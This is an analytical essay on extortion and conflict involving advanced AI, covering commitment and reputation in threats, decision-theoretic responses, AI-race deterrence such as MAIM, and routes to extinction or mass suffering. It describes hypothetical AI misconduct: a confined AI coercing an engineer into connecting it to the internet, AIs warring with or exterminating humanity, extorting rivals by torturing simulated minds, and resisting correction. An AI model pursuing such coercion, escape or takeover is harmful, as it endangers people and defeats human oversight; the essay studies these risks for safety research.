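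The United States demanded much more of North Vietnam than it had in the Cuban case, relative to what it could credibly threaten. It wanted North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. North Vietnam's critical risk was therefore much higher, and the risk it perceived was much lower. Many American officials nevertheless thought the balance of stakes was the same as in Cuba. The bombing that followed did not make North Vietnam yield. American planners had expected from the start to use some violence, so this isn't a pure case of a threat that failed and was then carried out, but it does show how success against one target can lead a threatener to misjudge the next.

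A threatener may also follow through to protect its reputation. If Alice expects to threaten other people, pressing the button once will be worth the $500 if it persuades even one of them to pay $1,000 instead of refusing. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because the company has future claims to consider. He also describes breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the threatener can carry out the first few as lessons.

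Reputation may be a weaker motive for an AI that can rewrite its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI caught breaking its word could win back trust by visibly changing what it wants. It would then lose less by damaging its reputation, and others would be less confident that it wanted to protect that reputation. But such an AI can also make its threats believable by giving itself a strong aversion to breaking its word, so that after a refusal it will prefer to carry out the threat.

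This is one form of automatic commitment. Ellsberg's lecture describes others, such as binding oneself irrevocably or staking something one would lose by backing down. Each makes a threat more believable by making it harder to abandon, which becomes a problem once the threat fails. Alice and Bob would then both prefer that she not press the button. But they may disagree about how to release her from the commitment, because Bob might have to pay something under one arrangement and nothing under another. And if Alice had left herself an obvious way out, Bob would have had less reason to believe her threat. Schelling concludes that the two may be unable to undo the commitment even though both want to.

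Finally, a threatener may partly want the harm. Suppose Alice is slightly spiteful and values every dollar Bob loses as a gain of 5 cents to herself. Destroying his $10,000 is then worth $500 to her, which exactly offsets the cost of pressing the button. She loses nothing by following through, so her threat is highly credible. Slightly stronger spite undermines extortion. Above about 5.6 cents per dollar, Alice would want to press the button even after Bob had paid, so he would gain nothing by paying unless she could bind herself not to press it.

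Bob's critical risk depends on that assurance. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice will press the button even after he pays, he should pay only if the chance of her pressing it after a refusal is above 28%. An extortionist therefore needs the target to believe both the threat and the promise not to carry it out after payment. When the promise is doubtful, some targets will refuse even though the extortionist intends to carry out the threat.

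### The case for never giving in

If Alice can predict that Bob will refuse, threatening him gains her nothing, and carrying out the threat would cost her $500. A target that everyone knows will refuse should therefore get no threats from people who threaten only for gain. Paying invites more demands. If one payment to Alice would lead two other people to extort $1,000 each from Bob, giving in really costs him $3,000, and his critical risk rises from 10% to 30%.

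Governments reason this way about ransom. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers terrorists who threaten to kill an American journalist unless the United States pays $1 million. The government may value a citizen's life at far more than that, but paying would strengthen the terrorists and encourage other groups to take hostages. The major Western powers jointly committed through the G8 not to pay such ransoms, though according to Baumann only the United States and Britain kept the commitment. He thinks refusal is the better policy under the circumstances but not as a matter of principle, since a country with less prestige to lose may reasonably choose to pay.

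An AI could make refusal part of its goals. Miller and colleagues imagine one that publicly gives itself a large penalty for yielding to blackmail. In the button example, a penalty worth more than $9,000 would make Bob refuse even if he were certain Alice would press the button.

Such a penalty would also protect an AI against Pascal's mugging, a form of extortion in which the threatened harm is so vast that the target pays despite thinking the threat is almost certainly empty. If someone demands $1,000 and threatens harm worth a quadrillion dollars, the critical risk is one in a trillion. An agent that only compares expected losses would pay anyone whose threat it thought more likely than that to be real.

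Once Alice has threatened Bob, whether he should refuse depends partly on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Under causal decision theory, Bob should judge each action by its effects. Nothing he does now can undo Alice's threat, so he should pay if the risk that she carries it out exceeds 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, which treats Bob's choice as the output of a decision procedure. If Alice decided whether to threaten Bob by working out what this procedure would do, its output determines both his answer and her prediction. A procedure that gives in will attract threats, but Alice won't threaten Bob if she correctly predicts that he will refuse. Bob should therefore refuse even after receiving a demand.

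The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that refusing is bad advice for someone who has already received a threat. Refusing would ruin Bob, and it doesn't help him that refusers seldom face threats. Becoming the kind of person who refuses may well be useful, but it does not follow that refusing is the rational choice when the threat comes. The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that we can always say whether a prediction depends on someone's decision procedure or only on outward signs that correlate with it. If Alice picked Bob because people from his town usually pay, his decision procedure did not influence her.

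A defender can reply that we should judge a procedure by how well it does across all the situations it might face, including those in which Alice makes no threat because she foresees a refusal. The critics don't accept that standard for judging a single choice.

This dispute matters less for the design of AI systems than it may seem. An agent that follows causal decision theory and can make binding commitments would also commit in advance to refusing threats if this would prevent enough of them. Both sides can therefore agree that a policy of refusal is valuable when threateners respond to it.

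### When refusal doesn't deter

We can estimate how reliably a policy of refusal must deter threats to cost Bob less than paying. Suppose a policy of paying would bring him exactly one demand, for $1,000. If he adopts a policy of refusal, Alice threatens him only when she mistakenly expects him to pay, and she then presses the button. Refusal costs him less on average only if her chance of making this mistake is below 10%, so the policy has to prevent more than nine out of ten threats. The proportion is the same if a reputation for paying would bring three demands, because paying would then cost $3,000 but there would also be three threats to prevent.

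A policy of refusing to give in to threats works best against threateners that accurately predict the refusal, and it may be disastrous against those that predict carelessly. It does not deter a threatener that faulty training has made insensitive to its own losses.

Accurate prediction doesn't necessarily protect Bob from extortion either. Baumann imagines two agents with visible source code that can simulate each other perfectly. Alice might leave Bob alone because she foresees that he will refuse to pay. Or she might commit to carrying out her threat if he refuses, and Bob, foreseeing this, might pay. Baumann finds both outcomes plausible and sees no obvious solution, even in this idealised case. If only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may have the advantage. For example, an AI that can predict a human perfectly will notice any commitment the human makes, but it cannot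 make its own commitments visible to the human.

The timing of commitments matters for the same reason. A target's obstinacy can deter a threatener who learns of it before committing, but Schelling points out that both sides lose if the threatener learns of it afterwards. A policy of refusal therefore exposes an agent to the commitment races described earlier. An agent might try to escape this by following an updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that looked best before any evidence came in. Such an agent may disregard whatever made a threat credible. But a threatener could disregard evidence of a target's resolve in the same way, and how two such agents would fare against each other remains an open question.

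Threateners may also be unable to tell who would refuse to pay. Anyone can claim that they never give in, and people who would pay have good reason to claim it too. Suppose Alice cannot tell them apart and 40% of her targets would pay. Her threats are profitable when more than a third of targets pay, so she threatens everybody. The 60% who refuse suffer the full harm, and each threat destroys $6,300 on average. If the share who would pay fell below a third, she would stop making threats.

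Refusal is thus partly a public good, like vaccination. People who refuse make extortion less profitable, which benefits all potential targets. But as long as enough other people pay, each refuser still loses $10,000 instead of the $1,000 that paying would have cost. Some potential targets will prefer to pay and let others refuse.

Another objection is that threateners might punish agents for adopting a policy of refusal. Baumann raises this possibility in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* as a reason to prefer surrogate goals, which redirect threats without making them less profitable. He admits that the argument is not conclusive. The threat to punish refusers is itself a threat, and an agent that has adopted the policy early enough can refuse it too. But a threatener that is already committed to punishing the policy will do so anyway.

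An agent can't refuse all extortion unless it can recognise it. Miller and colleagues compare a negotiator who insists on $80 out of $100 with one who insists on $50, and with a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95. All three withhold something unless the other side meets their terms. An AI that treated every firm demand as blackmail would lose valuable deals and might start needless fights. If it used a narrower definition, extortionists would look for threats that fell just outside it.

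### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed a rule for hard bargaining that avoids the choice between always accepting unfair offers and always refusing them. Suppose two agents can share 10 units if they agree on a split and will get nothing otherwise. You think an even split is fair, but the other agent claims 6 and offers you 4. Always accepting rewards the other agent for claiming 6, but always refusing means you both get nothing even when you honestly disagree about what is fair.

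The rule is to accept a claim of 6 with probability just under 5/6. The other agent can then expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done better to ask for the 5 you consider fair. You can expect about 3.3, compared with 4 if you always accepted such offers. Under this rule, you refuse greedier claims more often. For example, you accept a claim of 9 with probability just under 5/9.

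Agents that disagree only slightly about fairness would reach a deal most of the time. In the earlier dispute over 100 computer chips, one AI favoured a rule that gave it 67, and the other thought it should get 50. If the second AI followed Yudkowsky's rule, it would accept the claim to 67 about three times in four, whereas the rigid commitments we considered made war certain. A one-in-four chance of war is still frightening if war would destroy a city. The rule works by deterrence, so it achieves nothing against an agent that doesn't know about it, doesn't believe it will be followed or cannot revise its claim.

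It also gives a stricter answer to extortion than to unfair offers. If Alice always follows through, Bob could pay with any probability below one in three and still make her threats unprofitable. But Alice may be bluffing. She loses nothing when a bluff fails, so Bob can make bluffing unprofitable only by never paying. Zero is also the fair payment to someone who merely threatens to destroy your money.

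### Conditions that favour extortion

Extortion becomes more likely as the demand grows relative to the cost of following through, and as the threatened harm grows relative to the demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* and the earlier essay on feasibility add a number of circumstances that affect these quantities or the beliefs of the two sides:

- The target has something the threatener can use. Alice can take Bob's money, but if he owned only a PhD and she had a button to annul it, he would have nothing to give her.
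- The threatener can find out what the target values most. A target that hides its values makes it harder to choose an effective threat.
- The threatener can show that it will follow through. This is difficult if it can act only after the dispute is over. Baumann imagines a confined AI that threatens to kill an engineer, should it ever take over the world, unless he connects it to the internet. Once it had taken over, it would have no further reason to kill him.
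- The two sides can communicate, and the threatener can check that the target has complied. A kidnapper who can't reach the victim's family can't collect a ransom, and a target that can pretend to give in has less to fear.
- The threatener expects no retaliation and little loss of future trade. In most societies the law supplies the retaliation, which may be one of the main reasons why extortion is fairly rare.
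- Other agents are indifferent to extortion, or often give in to it themselves.

It is less clear whether having more potential targets makes extortion easier or harder. If Alice's button took $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob, she could threaten them one at a time, and each would have less reason to fight back. But if the ten reliably joined forces to punish her, she would face the same retaliation as before for a much smaller payment. She might threaten them all at once, but each would be tempted to let the others pay, and anyone who did pay would risk her pressing the button anyway because someone else had not.

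Several threateners might likewise compete for the same target, each making a worse threat than the last. The target could not satisfy them all, so at least some of the threats would probably be carried out. Baumann tentatively thinks such competition would not work well, because a target facing many demands has a stronger reason to refuse them all. If the threateners foresaw that, they would have little reason to start.

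Most agents that don't know whether they will make threats or face them would gain from a world with less extortion. On some decision theories, this gives a potential threatener a reason to hold back, because its choice is evidence of what similar agents will do when they can threaten it. The argument weakens once an agent becomes confident that it will never face threats itself, as an AI far stronger than its rivals might.

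## How conflict could lead to extinction, to mass suffering, or to both

No war has caused human extinction, and no act of extortion has caused suffering on a cosmic scale. A conflict involving advanced AI systems would do either only if several further things went wrong. Some of these have historical precedents, while others are speculative and involve machines nobody has built yet.

### Attacking before a rival's AI is ready

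Suppose the United States is close to completing an AI system that would let it dictate terms to every other country. China could wait and hope for generous treatment, or it could attack while it still has a chance. This is the commitment problem again, with China as the declining side.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) say China would fear another state gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every sphere of power for as long as it likes. They stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible, because the state would have to make itself almost safe from retaliation. But China would only have to believe it was possible, and such beliefs can form early. After DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

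*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that this fear would lead to war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take such a risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race could also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

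Historical precedents for preventive attacks are mixed. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The Metasophist's blog essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* notes that John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell favoured attacking the Soviet Union while it was developing its nuclear arsenal. American leaders thought the consequences would be too severe.

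The essay concludes that AI under its owners' control would not greatly increase the probability of war, even if one country suddenly pulled ahead. It argues that a weaker rival could not win a pre-emptive war and that a stronger one would fear nuclear retaliation. The first argument is unconvincing, because a state may prefer a war it will probably lose to an even worse peace, and it might only need to wreck some data centres. The fear of retaliation is a better reason to expect peace.

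The United States could also try to reassure China by committing itself to restraint. Patell and Guest see two main difficulties. A penalty that would stop a country from breaking its promise today may look trivial once AI has made that country far more powerful, and later leaders may not share the intentions of those who made the promise. Reassuring China is easier if it is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether the United States would abuse it. A modest reassurance might then be enough to make war seem the worse option.

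Even a nuclear war would not necessarily cause extinction. People in countries far from the fighting would probably survive the explosions, so extinction would require something else, such as a worldwide collapse of agriculture that no community could survive. Theories of preventive war explain why the fighting might start, but give no reason to expect it to kill everyone.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

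In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival powers keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects if they looked likely to produce superintelligence. No power would then have much to gain by starting such a project. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal by arguing that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If sabotage is likely anyway, the superpowers may as well make it predictable. They could agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see what goes on inside them.

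*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. In earlier cases of sabotage, the Allies targeted Nazi Germany's nuclear research, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme with malicious software, but neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

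Critics doubt the threat would be credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It adds that there is no obvious level of progress at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war.

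AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also focuses on what states can see. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty large AI projects is a bid for superintelligence, and that a state's spies detect 90% of these bids but wrongly flag 10% of the other projects. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a further assumption, that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds an AI smarter than people.

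The regime may also become less stable over time. If AI projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, states will be able to threaten them only with missile attacks, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a nuclear power would attack another's AI projects. If it would, MAIM might restrain both powers, but a false alarm could start a war. If it would not, preventive war is less likely than Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, but their scheme would not stop the race.

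### Racing without fighting

Hostility could lead to extinction even if nobody attacked, because rivals might build AI systems they cannot control. A commenter on the Metasophist's essay argued that an AI may stay aligned only while its owners keep its power within certain limits. Each side would then be tempted to exceed those limits a little to keep up. If each step carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, ten steps would carry a chance of about 40%.

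*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains formally why the danger might not restrain either side. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π,

where π is the chance of disarming the rival, *D* is the damage if that fails, and *I* is a fixed cost. With π at 0.5, *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the gain would have to exceed 1,020. Doubling *D* raises this threshold to 2,020, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

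In the model's AI race, the threshold for deploying a dangerous system does not depend on *D*, the size of the disaster. Waiting does not make a global catastrophe less likely, so a player has no reason to count the damage against deploying. This result assumes that one side's caution has no effect on the overall risk. If holding back made the other side more willing to hold back, the size of the disaster would matter.

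### Escalation that nobody planned

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle. As such systems speed up warfare, people have less time to decide, and governments may be tempted to let AI decide even whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that humans will keep control of these decisions. But Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them, and think a weaker state that was losing ground might find such a system attractive.

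Suppose a sensor wrongly reports a missile launch and an AI system recommends immediate retaliation. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a similar warning to be false, but a commander who trusted the AI and had only a minute to decide might not overrule it. An adversary might also have manipulated the system in advance.

AI could also make it harder to judge who is stronger. States can't count software capabilities the way they count missiles, and a state might enter a crisis unaware that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. Some analysts worry that AI will be able to locate the submarines and mobile launchers that states rely on for retaliation. Fearon doubts this, because states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. But a government that wrongly feared losing its weapons could still be quicker to use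 them.

AI could also make conflict less likely. It could help to monitor arms agreements, and it might be less prone than people to panic and wishful thinking. It is unclear whether these effects would outweigh those that make conflict more likely. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts debate whether AI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons within reach of more people.

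The spread of such weapons may be the more direct route to extinction, because they could include new biological weapons, and a disease can reach people far from any battlefield. To cause extinction, the disease would still have to spread almost everywhere, get past every quarantine and resist every treatment. No war has yet involved a weapon that could do this.

### War between humanity and AI systems

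Goldstein asks whether humans and AIs with conflicting goals would fight or reach a deal. He considers only AIs that reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have as little need to bargain with us as we have to bargain with ants.

The AIs could fight such a war without a state of their own. They might begin with strikes against companies that employ AI workers, then pool money and set up police forces to protect one another. Or they might fight a guerrilla war from within human countries, perhaps because people had given them no rights.

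Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war to argue that its usual reasons to expect peace are weaker between humans and AIs. The two sides would find it hard to agree on who was likely to win. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of military victory, and there would be no earlier war between them to learn from. They may also analyse the same evidence in different ways. Many people might assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put the chance of human victory close to 100%. Both sides would have reason to bluff, and this uncertainty would make bluffs more effective.

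The balance of power would also keep changing. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers train them with more data and computing power, and they may come to improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the hardest changes to bargain over. Some deals would also shift the balance, for example by weakening AIs that accept an off-switch or strengthening AIs that humans allow to improve themselves.

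Goldstein's most distinctive argument is about why such a war might escalate. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and its enemy gets 0.3. Suppose a side thinks its enemy will show restraint with probability *q*. Its average payoff is then 0.4*q* from restraint and 0.1 + 0.2*q* from total war, so it should show restraint only if *q* is above one half.

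Human enemies have sometimes restrained their wars by observing conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Such limits tend to work when both sides have something similar to lose. An army may spare the enemy's cities to protect its own, but AIs may have no cities or civilians to protect. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, so people could not attack them without killing other people.

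This is a good argument that a war between roughly equal sides would be hard to limit. But total war, in Goldstein's sense, aims to incapacitate the enemy, and AIs could do that without killing everyone. Extinction would require the AIs to win and then judge the survivors too dangerous or too much in the way to leave alive.

### Would opponents settle into peace instead?

Creatures with opposed interests usually find ways to coexist. People could probably destroy many more jellyfish, but it is easier to swim elsewhere, and they protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Rival gangs and companies seldom try to destroy each other because they can usually earn more by running their own business.

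AIs with alien goals might trade with us, avoid us or ignore us. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to exterminate humanity, but also to find new sources of energy or pay people for useful work. We therefore can't infer from an AI's ability alone that it would choose extermination.

Goldstein's analysis suggests that humanity's experience of keeping the peace may not carry over to AI, because people gained it in a world where power usually changed slowly and opponents understood each other's weaknesses. A truce that suited both sides in January might not suit an AI that had become ten times as capable by June. An AI that was indifferent to people could also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison of humanity to ants whose nest lies in the path of a hydroelectric scheme.

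The historical record also includes many pairs, such as humans and plankton, that rarely want the same thing, so their coexistence provides little evidence about two powers that want the same land and electricity. Still, the reply shows only that past peace is an unreliable guide to a period of rapid change. Slower growth in AI capabilities, or profitable trade between humans and AIs, might preserve the conditions under which rivals have learned to live together.

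### People as bystanders

AI systems could go to war even if all of them obeyed their owners. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each AI with the people it serves will not prevent conflict if those people have diverging interests. AIs that serve only themselves could also go to war.

Suppose two such AIs fight over energy and computing power. Each would have reason to destroy the other's power stations and factories, which people also depend on. Human leaders usually hesitate to use weapons that would kill them and their families. An AI with copies of itself stored in distant places might survive almost anything, and a biological weapon would not harm it. It could therefore accept more destruction than a sane human leader would.

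In the early years, however, AIs would depend on people to repair machines, make chips and run power grids, so an AI that killed everyone would soon break down. This protection would last until robots could do all that work, but it might fail sooner if an AI expected to lose the war whatever it did. We have no historical example of a war between parties that could outlive the human species, so this route to extinction rests almost entirely on theory.

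### Suffering that someone chooses

In most of these wars, people would die as a side effect of fighting over something else. A state can destroy a data centre without wanting the neighbouring city to suffer, and an AI can take over farmland without caring whether anyone starves. Enough destruction and indifference could therefore cause extinction even if nobody wanted people to die. Agential suffering, by contrast, happens because someone cares whether people suffer. A threatener uses it to pressure a target who cares about the victims, while a spiteful agent wants it for its own sake.

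An AI with power over people or other sentient beings could threaten to make them suffer unless a second AI that values them hands over computing power. If the second AI refused, the first might carry out the threat, by the same logic as in the example of Alice's button. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that two highly intelligent agents may start with different assumptions about each other's private information, and so disagree about whether a threat is credible. The target might then refuse because it wrongly believes the threat is a bluff.

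Prolonged suffering is harder to inflict than death. Alice pressed her button once and paid $500. If she had to pay $500 a year to keep harming Bob, she would have a new reason to stop every year. Suffering on a vast scale therefore requires something that makes the threatener continue, such as a commitment it cannot undo, a reputation it still wants to protect, or a desire for the harm itself.

Another motive for harming people could be to punish a defeated AI. Victors in human wars have often taken reprisals, partly to warn others and partly for revenge. A defeated AI may be unable to suffer, so an enemy that wanted to hurt it would have to harm something it valued, and people would be the obvious target if it valued them.

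A desire to punish can persist after punishment stops being useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk draws on research into how aggression and spite evolved to suggest several ways AIs might come to value harm for its own sake. Training might reward an AI for punishing others who depart from its preferred outcome, or for showing that it will accept heavy losses to win a dispute. Competition between groups could favour members that harm outsiders.

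The Center leaves open why such preferences would lead to vast suffering in particular. An AI trained to make its opponents lose might be content to take their resources or lower their scores. The evolutionary research makes it plausible that some AIs would become hostile, but it is more speculative that any would specifically want others to feel pain.

People could also inflict the harm. Goldstein warns that leaders may blame AIs for lost jobs, and that people sometimes enjoy the suffering of groups they see as outsiders. If AI systems can suffer, they could be victims of human cruelty as well as a danger to us.

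### Why digital minds could raise the scale

If digital minds could suffer, an agent able to create them could harm more victims, and for longer, than a tyrant, who can harm only the people within reach and only until they die. It could also multiply the suffering by copying those minds. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can duplicate a trained AI system very easily, so one expensive training run can yield millions of copies.

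Suppose a computer could run such a mind 1,000 times faster than a human brain, and an agent ran a billion copies. Together they would live through a trillion years of experience in one year, about 125 times as much as the eight billion people now alive. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a fairly small part of a future civilisation could contain far more suffering than Earth has today.

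Digital minds would also change extortion. If an AI's target cared about all sentient beings, the AI could create hostages instead of capturing them, perhaps in a place where nobody could rescue them or check how it treated them. The computing power might cost too little to restrain a civilisation with enormous resources.

All this depends on whether digital minds can suffer, which remains disputed. If they can't, carrying out a threat against them would hurt nobody. The threat could still succeed, because the party being extorted would only have to believe that they might suffer.

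### When one conflict causes both

The table sets out each route, along with the step that has the least support.

| Route | Cause | Who is harmed | Result | Least supported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war between states | Fear of a rival's coming AI advantage | Both populations, and perhaps neutral countries | Extinction | The war kills everyone |
| Reckless race | Rivals take growing risks to keep up | Everyone | Extinction; suffering depends on the AI's aims | An uncontrolled AI leaves no survivors |
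| Unplanned escalation | False alarms, haste and misjudged strength | Both populations, and perhaps neutral countries | Extinction | The weapons or their effects reach everyone |
| War between humans and AIs | Disputed strength, shifting power and no shared limits | People, and AIs if they can suffer | Extinction; suffering if either side is cruel | The AIs win and leave no survivors |
| War between AIs | Failed bargaining or incompatible demands | Human bystanders | Extinction | AIs can manage without people |
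| Executed threat | A target refuses to give in | People or digital minds the target cares about | Suffering, or extinction if that was the threat | The harm reaches a cosmic scale |
| Punishment after defeat | Revenge, or a warning to others | Whatever the loser valued | Suffering, possibly followed by extinction | The victor keeps punishing |
| Spite | A preference for others' losses | Rivals and those they care about | Suffering, extinction or both | Training produces a desire for pain |

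The same people cannot be extinct and suffering at once. Suffering might come before extinction, but an agent that wants to prolong the suffering of living people has to keep some of them alive.

Digital minds remove this restriction. Suppose A values sentient beings of every kind, and B threatens to create a billion suffering minds unless A surrenders its territory. A refuses, B carries out the threat, and A attacks to stop it. The war makes Earth uninhabitable and humanity goes extinct, but B survives elsewhere and keeps the suffering minds running. This combined outcome requires more to go wrong than extinction or suffering alone.

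Extinction without deliberate suffering is easier to imagine. If a single AI defeated all its rivals and did not care about people, it might kill everyone while using the planet's resources. It would have no one left to threaten and no reason to be cruel. A long stalemate between AIs might be less deadly but give them many more chances to make threats.

### How likely are these outcomes?

Several of these analyses give no numerical estimate. Goldstein calls the chance of war between humanity and AI "significant". The Center on Long-Term Risk assumes in its overview that catastrophic conflict is likely enough to warrant concern, but acknowledges that some very smart people disagree. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out a framework of variables that affect whether a state would attack. Patell and Guest report that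 experts differ dramatically about preventive war, with Burdette and colleagues at the low end and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

Better-known estimates cover a different range of risks. In a survey of AI researchers that Goldstein cites, the median respondent gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That figure covers every way AI might cause such an outcome, including many that don't involve war. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century, which excludes wars between states whose AIs follow instructions.

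Probability estimates for any one route are fragile because they combine several uncertain steps. Extinction through preventive war requires five: a state fears a rival's AI, it attacks, the attack starts a major war, the war involves nuclear or biological weapons, and those weapons kill everyone. If each step has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction by this route is about 0.2%. At 60% per step, it is about 8%.

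## Does caring about human values make an aligned AI a target?

A threat works only if the target cares about the harm. An AI that cares about people doesn't want them to suffer, so a rival could use their suffering as leverage. If the AI wanted only paperclips, the standard example of a goal that is worthless to us, a rival would not have this reason to hurt people. Making an AI care about people might therefore expose them to a danger they would not otherwise face.

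We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. Threateners choose harms that their targets mind.
2. An aligned AI minds human suffering, whereas an AI that values only paperclips minds only the loss of paperclips.
3. Some rival can cause suffering cheaply and can credibly threaten to do so.
4. Some targets refuse, and some threateners then carry out their threats.
5. Aligning an AI can therefore increase the expected suffering from threats.

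Suppose B wants 100 computer chips from A. If A values only paperclips, B can threaten to melt some paperclips, and the world loses them if A refuses. If A cares about people, B can threaten to torture a million people, and refusing could be a catastrophe.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is concerned about threats "against altruistic values" from people assisted by AI as well as from AI systems. The Alignment Newsletter's reviewer thought the most plausible path to s-risks was through conflict and threats that are carried out. A second contributor thought extortion could well matter, but worried more about AIs that behave badly in unfamiliar situations and resist correction.

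According to Baumann, if an AI controls important resources and uses techniques to infer what people want, a rival might threaten to do whatever would most violate those wishes, such as killing people. Alignment would then expose people to death as well as suffering.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) suggests giving an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. It warns that if the fallback goal were reducing suffering, and several advanced AI systems existed, the others would have an incentive to create large amounts of suffering to coerce that AI.

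### Why a rival might choose suffering

Threateners, almost by definition, choose harms their targets want to avoid, but every target wants to avoid many harms. Nearly every AI needs energy and computing power, so a rival could threaten an AI's power stations whether that AI cared about people or paperclips. Caring about people gives the rival one more possible threat, which the rival will choose only if it takes fewer resources or is more effective than the others.

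Caring about human values might well make an aligned AI a target for extortion. Suppose an aligned AI, A, has machines that it values at 1,000 units of resources, and guards them well enough that B, an AI trying to extort it, would need 200 units to destroy them. B could instead use 10 units to run simulated people in agony on its own computers, which A would mind just as much. A can't guard these people in advance because B hasn't created them yet.

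Human values and a goal like making paperclips also differ in how bad a threatener can make the outcome. If an AI wants only paperclips and expects to make a million, a rival can at worst leave it with none. An AI that cares about suffering regards some futures as worse than an empty universe, and a rival with enough computing power could keep adding to the suffering. Some inhuman goals also put no limit on how bad the outcome can get. An AI that hated staples could be threatened with ever more of them, but carrying out that threat would hurt nobody else.

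General goodwill may not provide much protection. Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's argument that future civilisations might arrange matter to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible from each unit of energy. If both took the same amount of energy, even a weak tendency towards benevolence could leave more pleasure than suffering in the world. Sotala and Gloor reply that civilisations might also create such suffering to extort those who want to reduce it, which could happen even if hardly anyone was cruel.

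### People who care are targets anyway

Governments, companies and families also care about suffering, and someone with a powerful AI could threaten any of them even if no AI were aligned. Comparing an aligned AI with a paperclip maximiser therefore exaggerates how much alignment adds to the risk of extortion.

How much an aligned AI adds to the risk of extortion depends on who would otherwise control the resources. Extortion is profitable only against a target that both cares and has something to give. If paperclip-loving AIs had taken everything from humanity, the survivors would care about one another but have nothing to surrender, like the man in Baumann's earlier example who owned only a PhD. An aligned AI would meet both conditions, but so would a prosperous humanity without one. Removing this vulnerability completely would require leaving everything worth having to agents that don't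 care about suffering.

The kind of alignment also matters. An AI with intent alignment tries to do what its overseers want and need not care about people itself. If its overseers care about suffering, B can threaten to cause it, and they may order their AI to hand over the chips. If they are callous, B gains nothing by threatening to harm strangers, but the overseers may use their own AI to threaten others. B therefore has a reason to make the threat if either the AI or the people who direct it care about the victims.

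This makes it hard to avoid the problem by building obedient AIs with no values of their own. Such an AI might be a less obvious target, but a threatener could directly threaten its overseers, who are probably easier to frighten.

### Rivals, defence and deterrence

Miller and colleagues point out that an AI far more powerful than everyone else need not worry about how others treat it. Sotala and Gloor think an aligned AI should try to reach roughly that position by establishing a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, and use its power to prevent suffering. It would still be exposed to threats on the way there, and perhaps again much later if it met an AI from another civilisation.

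Aligning an AI adds a possible target for threats, but it also removes a possible threatener. A misaligned AI might make threats itself, whereas an AI that cared about people would be reluctant to torture them to gain some chips.

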